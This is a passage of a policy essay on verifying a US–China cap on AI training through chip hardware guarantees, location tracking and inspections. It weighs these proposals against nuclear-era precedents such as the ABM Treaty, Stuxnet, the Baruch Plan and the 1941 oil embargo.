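Continuations argues that both countries would still gain. Companies could wait for customers to catch up with what AI can already do, China could build up demand at home, and America could fix its energy policy. Wenger accepts that share prices would probably fall. A power cap seems a more realistic first agreement than MIRI's treaty, because neither government would have to show the other its training code or ban any research. It would buy time but would not stop a government determined to build superintelligence with the chips it had.

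### Chips that check themselves

Permanent inspectors in every data centre would be expensive and unwelcome. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes building part of the checking into the hardware. A small "guarantee processor" would sit with each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case and disable the device if anyone interfered with it.

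The processor could sign statements about the chip's work, such as how much computing power a training run used or how a model scored on a safety test. A developer could prove that a run stayed under a limit without revealing the run's exact size. The processor could also restrict the chip's use, such as by blocking a large unauthorised training run, or by stopping the chip when its operating licence expired or the chip was too far from its expected location.

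Signed statements are useful only if someone will punish a country that stops providing them, whereas a processor that blocks prohibited work does so even on a smuggled chip. But the processor can enforce only rules that it can apply from technical information. It could enforce a training cap fairly easily, though it could not detect whether someone was looking for security holes to fix them or to exploit them.

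All or most member states would have to sign any change to the rules, so no government could relax them alone. A government could still leave the agreement by making new chips without the processor, but that would take time, and the others could respond.

Aarne and Petrie discuss two promises that a leading country could make for strategic stability. It could promise to preserve the balance of power, by capping training, sharing its models or letting others veto its largest runs. Or it could keep its lead but promise not to threaten other countries' sovereignty, for example by never building defences that made their nuclear weapons useless. They expect a leader to prefer the promise about sovereignty, which resembles the restraint that Patell and Guest describe. A country that is behind would prefer a guaranteed balance of power, and would want it early, while it still had something to bargain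 with. The promise about sovereignty is much harder to verify, because checking it could require monitoring a country's entire research system.

The simplest veto would let each bloc of countries switch off much of the other's computing power by refusing to renew the licences for its chips. Aarne and Petrie call this a less explosive variant of MAIM. It requires no bombing, and a government can reverse a mistaken shutdown. A country whose chips had been switched off could still retaliate, since it doesn't need AI chips to withhold a licence.

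With 30-day licences, 100,000 chips could perform another 10²⁶ FLOP after a rival decided to stop them, which is most of a frontier run. One-week licences would reduce that to about a fifth of a run. But shorter licences would also make a lost connection or a diplomatic quarrel more likely to shut down ordinary businesses.

### How ready the technology is

Robust versions of this hardware do not exist yet. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it would take two to five years to develop mechanisms that could resist a capable state, though weaker ones might take only months. Producing new chips with these mechanisms might then take about four years. Modifying existing chips could take only one or two years if authorities were already tracking them. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027 or 2028, these mechanisms will probably come too late to help with the first of them.

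Location checks are much closer to being ready for use. A server at a known place sends a signal to a chip and times the reply. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away and can't be in China. A slow reply proves little, because network delays may have caused it. The check also can't show what the chip is computing.

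Dorsey (2026) reports in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that developers have demonstrated such checks on Nvidia's H100. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) finds that a system of this kind, backed by physical inspections, would be feasible at a "non-trivial cost" and would give investigators useful leads. It also warns that policymakers have paid too little attention to the system's shortcomings.

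The chip industry may be less sceptical of tracking in private than in public. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, says representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, told him in technical discussions that the company could track its chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm this.

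Foster is a sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which would require such checks on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the act in March, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By 8 December the House had added the act to the annual defence bill, which Congress was on track to pass within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report.

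The act may be weaker than its name suggests. The March text gave the Commerce Department a year to impose a requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that a smuggler who knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. The Senate version would also have the department study tamper protection and ways to verify what a chip is doing. Under the timetable in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, a requirement based on that study could come as late as three years after the law passes, at the end of 2029.

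The act also covers only chips outside the United States. It would help Washington find smuggled chips, but Beijing would learn nothing about American data centres. A US–China agreement could use the same technology only if American companies accepted the checks at home.

### Old chips, secret sites and better algorithms

Chips already in use have no guarantee processor. Scher and colleagues argue that adding one only to new chips would not be enough, because the danger depends on how many chips nobody is monitoring. The world's stock doubles about every nine months, so older chips will quickly become a smaller share of it, but if 100,000 H100s can finish a frontier run in five weeks today, they will still be able to do so in 2030. Aarne and Petrie would therefore take a census of existing chips and modify as many as possible.

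Koopmanschap and Barten guess that even a thorough census would miss about a million chips. The low cap on training provides some protection, because exceeding it takes much less computing than training a frontier model. At MIRI's faster speeds, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass the cap in 12 days but would need almost four years for the example frontier run, while 10,000 could finish that run in less than five months. The treaty therefore depends heavily on finding sites with 10,000 chips, which satellites can usually do, and less on finding every site with 1,000. To find hidden projects, it also relies partly on whistleblowers, to whom members would offer asylum.

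Better algorithms are a bigger threat to the cap. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds every year. The next table applies that rate to the example frontier run and to the largest unregistered cluster.

| Years of further progress | Training needed | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 240 years |
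| 2 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 27 years |
| 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3 years |
| 5 | 4.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1 year |

After five years, a cluster that nobody has to register could train a model as good as today's best models within a year. A single discovery could make this possible sooner. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, was worth nearly two years of progress. The reason for the research ban is that a fixed cap would otherwise work for only a few years.

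Aarne and Petrie are less worried. They argue that better algorithms also help whoever has the most chips, so the best-equipped developers will stay ahead and can build defences against weaker models. In their view, it would therefore be enough to govern the frontier as it advances. This is reasonable if the danger comes from criminals, but it doesn't help a treaty that stops the frontier from advancing. It also offers little protection if a small developer loses control of a model that is dangerous by itself.

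MIRI's draft concentrates on training because existing models did not seem able to advance AI research much at the time. They now appear to speed it up considerably. A treaty signed now would have to limit what existing models do as well as the training of new ones, and Scher and colleagues say this would need much more intrusive controls. Interviewing 5,000 researchers also provides less assurance when software can do some of their work.

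### Inspections and rival designs

Inspectors from a rival country could be spies. Under MIRI's draft, they would see training code and data but could not remove storage devices. Sensitive sites could have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors. Scher and colleagues list leaks as one of the drawbacks of their plan. Each country could also use the register to find nearly all of the other's AI chips. MIRI counts it as an advantage that concentrated chips are easier to strike if a country breaks the treaty, but a government that fears a first strike may see it as a danger.

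Hardware guarantees could reveal much less. A military data centre might have no outside connection and release only a short signed statement that it had followed the rules. But this would require trusting the chips instead of inspectors, and a country that designed the processor could hide a back door in it. Observers have long suspected the NSA of deliberately weakening two American encryption standards.

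Aarne and Petrie suggest that rivals design the hardware together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, each device could contain one processor from each bloc and stop working when the two disagree. The cost might rise from 5% to 10% of the chip's price, which seems affordable for an agreement this important.

Inspectors would still have to check the finished devices. If they tested one in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of detecting a batch of 1,000 compromised devices, but less than a 10% chance of detecting a batch of 100. A hundred chips are too few for a secret frontier training run, though a single compromised device might be enough to steal a model.

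Signed statements also depend on cryptography. A government that secretly found weaknesses like those Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed might be able to forge a chip's signature. Designers should use the newer, unaffected standards and make the cryptographic methods replaceable.

### Who would gain by signing now

China has less than a tenth as much AI computing power as the rest of the world. Under a training cap, America could not use its extra chips to train a better model, but it could still run many more copies of its existing models. The cap would come closer to freezing America's lead in existing models than to ending it, because American companies would keep their best systems and Chinese companies could not legally train equivalents. America would mainly give up the chance of a decisive advantage later, although Scher and colleagues say their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead".

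China would no longer fear that America was about to gain such an advantage. It would also get easier access to chips, since the draft presumes approval for sales between members. That would undo much of America's export control policy, although inspectors would know where the chips were. In return, China would have to accept limits on research into better AI chips while its industry is still behind, and it would need America's consent to import chipmaking machines. China has spent years trying to escape this dependence, so it may find those terms harder to accept than the training cap.

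A rough calculation shows why the leader is likely to hesitate more. Suppose a country values winning the race at 100, a verified halt at 50, losing at 0 and a loss of control at −100. If its chance of winning is w and the risk of losing control is r, racing is worth

100w(1 − r) − 100r

If the United States has an 80% chance of winning (w), it does better by signing only if it thinks the risk (r) is above 17%. China, with a 20% chance, should sign whatever the risk. If the American chance falls to 60%, the threshold falls to about 6%, and at even odds both countries should sign if there is any risk at all. An agreement should therefore be easiest to reach when neither country is confident of winning. But while they wait for that moment, chips spread, algorithms improve and checking becomes harder every year.

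Scher and colleagues concede that neither government is worried enough to sign their treaty. They suggest starting with smaller steps, such as telling each other where large data centres are, giving notice of major training runs and paying for research on verification. The new AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing could take up all three. The research is probably the most urgent, because secure hardware takes years to develop but a frightening incident could make both governments want a limit within weeks.

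## The historical analogies and how far they hold

No two governments have yet capped AI training or traded chips for safety commitments, so people debating these ideas rely heavily on history, especially the history of nuclear weapons. Some historical comparisons are much better evidence than others.

### Nuclear deterrence and the ABM Treaty

MAIM takes its name from MAD, or mutual assured destruction, which depends on enough of each side's nuclear forces surviving a surprise attack to retaliate. If a first strike destroyed 95% of a country's 1,000 warheads, the remaining 50 could still destroy dozens of the attacker's cities, so attacking would make no sense. Both superpowers put missiles on submarines largely so that they would survive a first strike.

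The United States and the Soviet Union also agreed to limit their missile defences. A country might be tempted to strike first if it could shoot down the few missiles its rival had left. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty therefore let each side defend only two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each, and a later protocol cut this to one site. Each side checked the other by satellite, and the treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Patell and Guest note that the United States also at times designed its nuclear forces for stability rather than for winning a war.

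The ABM Treaty is a fair precedent for MAIM's advice that governments leave their AI projects somewhat exposed to sabotage, but giving up missile defence was a much smaller sacrifice. Missile defence was expensive, worked badly and had no other use, whereas companies also need computer security to protect themselves from criminals. Compliance with the treaty was also easier to check, because satellites can see the large radars that missile defences need but can't see software patches.

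Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could gain from striking first. MAIM requires both sides to stay ready to strike first. Mazarr admits that the superpowers also built weapons suited to a first strike, but says their political leaders always understood that a large nuclear attack would be futile.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the parallel with MAD was only "pedagogical" and that their argument rests on the features of AI. They accept that MAD works through retaliation, whereas MAIM works through pre-emption, and they compare this pre-emption to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They add that MAD has lasted even though its assumptions, such as rational leaders and secure forces, have often fit reality poorly.

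The reply is logically sound, because a threat can deter without resembling MAD. But if MAIM differs from MAD, the long peace of the Cold War is no longer evidence that MAIM would be stable, and Iran is a much less reassuring example.

Mazarr's contrast is also slightly overstated. The hackers and missiles a country would use for sabotage are mostly outside its AI data centres. China could lose every training cluster and still attack American ones the next day, so it would keep a kind of second strike. That makes striking first less rewarding, but it also suggests that one act of sabotage could set off a series.

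The continued existence of nuclear deterrence could matter more than the analogy between nuclear weapons and AI. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even very advanced AI could not make a leader confident in a disarming strike, because nobody can test one in advance. The target could use decoys, move its missiles at random or, as one of Fearon's colleagues suggests, keep its missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal or Lake Qinghai. Even a perfect missile shield would not stop a bomb delivered by ship.

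If Fearon is right, a country that lost the race to superintelligence could still deter an invasion, and MAIM's premise of total domination is too strong. But some of the remedies Fearon mentions would be dangerous, such as missiles that take no further instructions after launch so that an enemy could not hijack them.

### American plans against China's bomb

Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as pre-emption, so past attacks on nuclear programmes are a better test of it than the Cold War standoff.

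In the early 1960s President Kennedy and his advisers considered bombing China's nuclear sites or sending covert paramilitary teams (National Security Archive, 2001). *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001) includes a Joint Chiefs of Staff study with options ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes. Officials were also interested in arranging an "accidental drop" with Moscow, presumably of bombs (Unredacted, *The Possibility of an Accidental Drop on Chinese Nuclear Facilities*, 2014).

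The Soviet ambassador showed no interest in joint action, and American intelligence was poor. In April 1962 the CIA did not yet know that a plant at Lanzhou was for enriching uranium. Analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium, but it used uranium.

Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, pointed out that a strike on China's nuclear facilities might miss some of them and that China could rebuild any that were destroyed. He also thought a nuclear China might behave less recklessly than many officials feared. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) describes a study that recommended relying on deterrence, because even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not remove the "basic asymmetry" in America's favour. In September 1964 the president's advisers opposed an unprovoked attack by America alone, and China tested its bomb a month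 later.

This case is encouraging because a superpower frightened by a rival's technology decided to live with it. But American leaders could safely wait because their own arsenal was vastly larger. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear weapons would not expect its arsenal to protect it while it waited. Whether the Chinese case is a good guide therefore depends largely on whether leaders come to share Fearon's view.

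### What attacks on nuclear programmes achieved

In other cases, governments did attack.

| Target | Attack | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant in Norway, 1942–43 | Norwegian saboteurs with Allied support | Germany never built a working reactor |
| Osirak reactor in Iraq, 1981 | Israeli air strike | Iraq began a secret weapons programme |
| Suspected reactor in Syria, 2007 | Israeli air strike | Syria did not rebuild it |
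| Centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, around 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm | Iran replaced the damaged machines within months |
| Enrichment plants in Iran, 2025 | Israeli and American air strikes | Iran shut inspectors out of the bombed sites |

Osirak is the most disputed case. Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux* argues that Israel's raid achieved its immediate aim of destroying the reactor but may have been a strategic failure. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which uses new Iraqi sources, finds that the attack set off a covert weapons programme that had not existed before, but also forced Iraq to take a harder and slower technical route. Ten years later, despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

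Of 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007, those in peacetime modestly delayed the target's programme. Wartime raids were less effective, often because the attackers did not know where the important facilities were.

The effect of an attack also seems to depend on how advanced the target's nuclear programme is. The Belfer Center's 2011 policy brief *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* suggests that a state with only a small programme may decide that rebuilding is not worthwhile. A state that has mastered the technology can rebuild faster, and the attack gives it a new reason to want a deterrent. Attacks therefore work best early, when the danger is least certain and they are hardest to justify.

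By that standard, the United States and China are both poor targets. They have thousands of people who know how to train advanced models, and the world's stock of AI chips doubles about every nine months. If a country's own stock were growing at that rate, normal deliveries would replace the lost chips in about five months if an attack destroyed half of them, and in about nine if it destroyed them all. Only an attack that also stopped deliveries, or wrecked the sites that house the chips, would cause a much longer delay.

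Stuxnet is the nearest precedent for the covert sabotage low on MAIM's escalation ladder. It changed the speed of Iran's centrifuges while showing their operators normal readings, and outside analysts estimated that it broke about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines at the targeted site. Press reports attribute it to the United States and Israel. Secrecy helped Stuxnet do damage, but the attack could not have worked as a warning while Iran's engineers were still looking for faulty parts.

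The strikes of June 2025 were far more destructive. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) says they destroyed or badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, apart from one at Isfahan that Iran had declared but inspectors have never visited. The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026) reports that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not know exactly where the Isfahan plant is or whether it holds nuclear material.

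The agency has also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium. Its estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). In November 2026 four Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling", as Murphy reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026).

Iran lost most of its known capacity to enrich uranium in the strikes, a bigger setback than Stuxnet caused. But a new war began in February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. It is too early to tell whether Iran's leaders have become more determined to build a bomb.

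For AI, the loss of inspections may be the most important part of the Iranian case. MAIM's supporters hope that the threat of sabotage will lead to inspections, but an actual attack could end them and push the remaining work into hidden sites. The attacker would then have even less evidence when deciding whether to strike again. Unlike Iran, both the United States and China have nuclear weapons they could use to retaliate.

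### The Baruch Plan and Open Skies

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, an American financier, presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Proposals for an international body to hold the most powerful AI chips are similar.

Under the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed in 1946, America would have given up its bombs only after a system of international control was working, and no country could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted America to disarm first and wanted to keep its veto. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

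The research that Hatz reviews attributes the plan's failure to growing Cold War tension, concern for sovereignty, excessive secrecy and American domestic politics. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is part of that review, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. But Stalin was already trying to build a bomb and might have rejected a fairer offer too.

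MIRI's draft treaty avoids one of the Baruch Plan's problems by making the United States and China register their chips by the same deadline. But its cap on training would leave American companies with the best models, and Beijing could object to that as Moscow objected to the Baruch Plan. The plan's failure is also a reason not to take away an accused country's vote on inspections, because a similar rule about punishment helped defeat it.

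The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 did better. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute this to timing, since by then each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to stop the bomb from spreading. That fits the earlier calculation that a limit on AI is easiest to agree on when neither side is confident of winning. It doesn't justify waiting, though, because the two countries reached that position by building thousands of nuclear weapons, and they were lucky to survive.

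In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed a more modest idea, Open Skies, which would let the two superpowers photograph each other's territory from the air. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev dismissed this as spying, and the next year America began flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union without permission. Countries signed an Open Skies treaty only in 1992, and it took effect in 2002. Its members, eventually 34, made more than 1,500 unarmed flights over one another's territory, with the host's officials on board. America left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

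Open Skies flights gave treaty members, including those with no spy satellites, pictures that they all accepted as genuine. A similar arrangement could help the United States and China agree on where the large data centres are, and pictures that both sides trust would be valuable in a crisis. But aerial photographs would add little to what satellites already show, and they wouldn't reveal what the chips are doing. An agreement might also come too late. Open Skies took 37 years from proposal to signing, while some forecasters expect superhuman AI researchers next year.

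### Nuclear fuel in return for inspections

In 1953 Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology under the name "Atoms for Peace". America then supplied reactors and fuel to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted safeguards (inspections and accounting of nuclear material). O'Keefe modelled Chips for Peace on this bargain, which has a mixed record.

India shows how both sides can let such a deal fail. In 1963 America agreed to supply fuel for two reactors at Tarapur for 30 years. In 1974 India misused foreign help by exploding a nuclear device made with plutonium from a different reactor, which Canada had provided for peaceful purposes. Congress then changed the terms halfway through the deal, passing a law in 1978 that required customers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection. India refused and American deliveries ended, but France took over the supply,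 which weakened the penalty.

The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes. This supports the earlier worry that shared chips could increase the temptation to cheat.

Chips would probably be harder to share safely than reactor fuel. Ordinary fuel needs a lot more processing before anyone can make a bomb from it, and a reactor uses it up. A chip that runs a hospital's software can also help train a dangerous model, and it keeps working for years. Renting out computing power is much more like the fuel trade, because the customer needs continued supply. But China would depend on its supplier far less than most of the countries that bought American fuel did.

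### CoCom and the Soviet bloc

From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies coordinated their controls on exports to communist countries through a committee in Paris called CoCom. It had no treaty and decided unanimously. The Soviet Union fell years behind in computing and relied heavily on copies of IBM machines. Its planned economy was partly responsible, so it is hard to say how much of the gap CoCom caused.

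Companies also evaded the controls. In the early 1980s the Japanese company Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union advanced milling machines with control equipment from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. American officials said the machines helped to make Soviet submarine propellers quieter. AI chips are much easier to smuggle because they fit in a suitcase.

Michael Mastanduno's history of CoCom, the Cold War export-control committee, *Economic Containment* (1992), finds that the allies cooperated best on goods with clear military value. They resisted when Washington wanted to damage the Soviet economy more broadly, and discipline also suffered when America sought many exceptions for its own exporters. This suggests that controls on chipmaking machines, where ASML and a few other firms matter most, can last if America keeps them narrow and follows them itself. By that standard, selling H200s to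 China while pressing the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their rules is risky.

But CoCom does not show that such controls are safe to use against China. The Soviet bloc made little that Western industry depended on, so it had few ways to retaliate, whereas China refines most of the minerals that chipmakers need. The Soviet Union also matched America in nuclear weapons despite CoCom. A rival that is years behind in computing overall can still put enough resources into one project to keep up.

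### The 1941 oil embargo on Japan

People who fear that chip controls could provoke a war often point to Japan in 1941. Japan bought around 80% of its oil from the United States. After Japanese troops moved into southern Indochina in July, President Roosevelt froze Japan's assets, and Britain and the Dutch East Indies imposed similar measures. Japan had roughly two years' supply of oil in reserve. Its leaders decided to seize the oilfields of South-East Asia while they still had fuel to fight, and in December they attacked Pearl Harbor to stop the American fleet from interfering.

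Edward Miller's *Bankrupting the Enemy* (2007) describes how the 1941 US freeze on Japanese assets became a complete embargo. Japan needed licences to buy oil and to use its dollars to pay for it, and officials led by Dean Acheson of the State Department did not release the money. Historians disagree about how far Roosevelt intended this. American chip controls and Chinese mineral controls also depend on licences that officials can quietly delay, so a government could cause much more alarm than its leader intended.

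America's terms for restoring trade also mattered. It wanted Japan to withdraw from China, where Japan had been fighting since 1937. Japan's leaders thought withdrawal would be worse than losing the oil, so even a reliable promise to resume supply would not have persuaded them. A demand that China give up advanced AI could meet the same refusal, but a request for safety tests probably would not.

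The comparison with the oil embargo on Japan exaggerates how quickly a chip embargo would hurt. Ships use up oil, but chips keep working, so a country cut off from new chips does not have to fight before its supply runs out. The embargo would limit the growth of its computing power, which could still make a government that believed superintelligence was near think it had little time left to act. Japan could also hope to capture oilfields and use them, whereas China could not keep captured Taiwanese chip factories running for long.

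### Trade before the First World War

Before 1914, many Europeans hoped that trade would make a great war irrational. Norman Angell argued in *The Great Illusion* (1910) that conquest was no longer profitable because modern economies depended heavily on one another. Britain and Germany went to war even though Britain was Germany's largest export market. Angell was right that war would be ruinous, but leaders can start a ruinous war if they fear the alternative more.

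Dale Copeland's *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) offers an explanation for both 1914 and 1941. Dependence on trade restrains a country while its leaders expect the trade to continue. Once they expect a rival to cut them off, the same dependence becomes a reason to fight early. The theory fits Japan well but Germany less neatly, because many historians put more weight on alliances, military plans and the fear that Russia would complete a huge rearmament programme by about 1917.

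Germany's fear of a stronger Russia may be the most useful part of the 1914 comparison for AI. Some German generals preferred war in 1914 to war a few years later because they thought they knew roughly when Russia would become too strong. Forecasts that give a date for superhuman AI could similarly lead a government to prefer an early conflict to a later one, whether or not the forecasts are right.

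Copeland's argument also suggests that the length of a supply guarantee matters as much as its size. Short extensions of the trade truce between Washington and Beijing keep goods moving but do little to convince either country that it could still buy chips or rare earths two years from now.

### What carries over to a general-purpose technology

Many critics reject nuclear comparisons altogether because AI has uses throughout the economy and private companies build most of it. Hatz's review defends the comparison because it gives people a vocabulary for discussing deterrence, warns them about ideas that have failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to take seriously. Hatz argues that none of these benefits requires a close similarity, and that discovering that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson.

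This is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but a weak defence of the proposals people draw from it. If both similarities and differences count in the comparison's favour, hardly any evidence could count against it. The Baruch Plan makes international control of AI easier to imagine, but no more likely to succeed.

The wide use of AI is the biggest obstacle to arms control. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that the equipment for making nuclear weapons is visible and has few other uses, while civilian and military AI are often identical. Inspectors would have to see too many commercial and military secrets to tell them apart. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military systems recognisably different, for example by giving them distinct hardware. This could work for weapons but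 would help little with superintelligence, which a civilian laboratory could develop.

The nuclear analogy holds better for controlling physical materials. Mauricio Baker, one of the researchers in Hatz's review, thinks that checking an AI agreement could become about as manageable as checking a nuclear one if inspectors concentrate on chips. But chips give off no radiation to help inspectors find them, and anyone who steals a finished model can copy it, which nobody can do with a bomb.

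Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its extraordinary security, and Toby Ord concludes that a leading AI project should expect its main ideas to leak too. Rivals would stay close behind, so he warns developers against leaving safety work until just before they build very powerful AI. Commercial laboratories are generally less secure than Los Alamos was, so they probably have even less reason to count on a long lead.

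The part of nuclear history most applicable to AI may be the safety regulation of civilian power. Private companies run many American nuclear power stations, and regulators make them show that a reactor is safe enough before they operate it. Several works in Hatz's review recommend the same for AI, along with clear rules on who pays for a disaster and a duty to report accidents. Either government could adopt such rules without the other's consent and without having to check what the other is doing.
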